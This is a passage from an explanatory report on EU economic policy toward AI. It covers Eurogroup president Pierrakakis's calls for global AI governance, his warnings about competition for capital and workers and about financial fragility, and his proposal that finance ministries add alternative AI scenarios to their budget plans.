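Finance ministers have mostly continued their discussions. In July, the Eurogroup had already approved its work programme to mid-2027, according to the Council of the EU. Two weeks after the Dublin meeting, Pierrakakis told the Athens Democracy Forum that governments had to adapt much faster to AI and that no state was strong enough to manage it alone. He called for a global system of governance (Παπαδόπουλος, 2026, *Πιερρακάκης*).

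Pierrakakis's speech at London Business School, which the Eurogroup published on 1 December, went further than the Dublin paper in some respects. He described AI as three economic shocks and also warned that governments now compete with technology companies for capital, energy and skilled workers, at a time when borrowing is no longer cheap. For example, a data centre developer may already have hired the electricians a country needs for its power grid.

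He also discussed the financial danger that the IMF left out. The Brussels Times reports that he compared the present with the dot-com boom and distinguished AI's long-term potential from the price of AI-linked assets. He added that banks relying on similar models and data could make the financial system "collectively more fragile".

Pierrakakis expects "mass transition" rather than mass unemployment, with people retraining repeatedly over longer careers. That is a hopeful reading of the evidence, since many former call centre workers have moved to jobs that pay less and retraining works slowly. There is better support for his point about productivity, that giving staff access to AI is different from redesigning an organisation around it. This fits the ECB's finding that most firms use AI but very few use it significantly.

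Pierrakakis called for Europe to mobilise its savings, integrate its capital markets and adopt an explicit strategy for using AI across the economy. The first two have been on the ministers' agenda for years. His most practical proposal was for finance ministries to include "alternative AI scenarios" in their medium-term budget plans.

Ministries could start doing this before any new EU legislation. In the earlier tax example, revenue ranges from €355 billion to €363.6 billion, depending on whether AI raises growth and whether labour's share of income falls. Scaled up to an economy the size of the EU's, that €8.6 billion difference would be about €160 billion a year.
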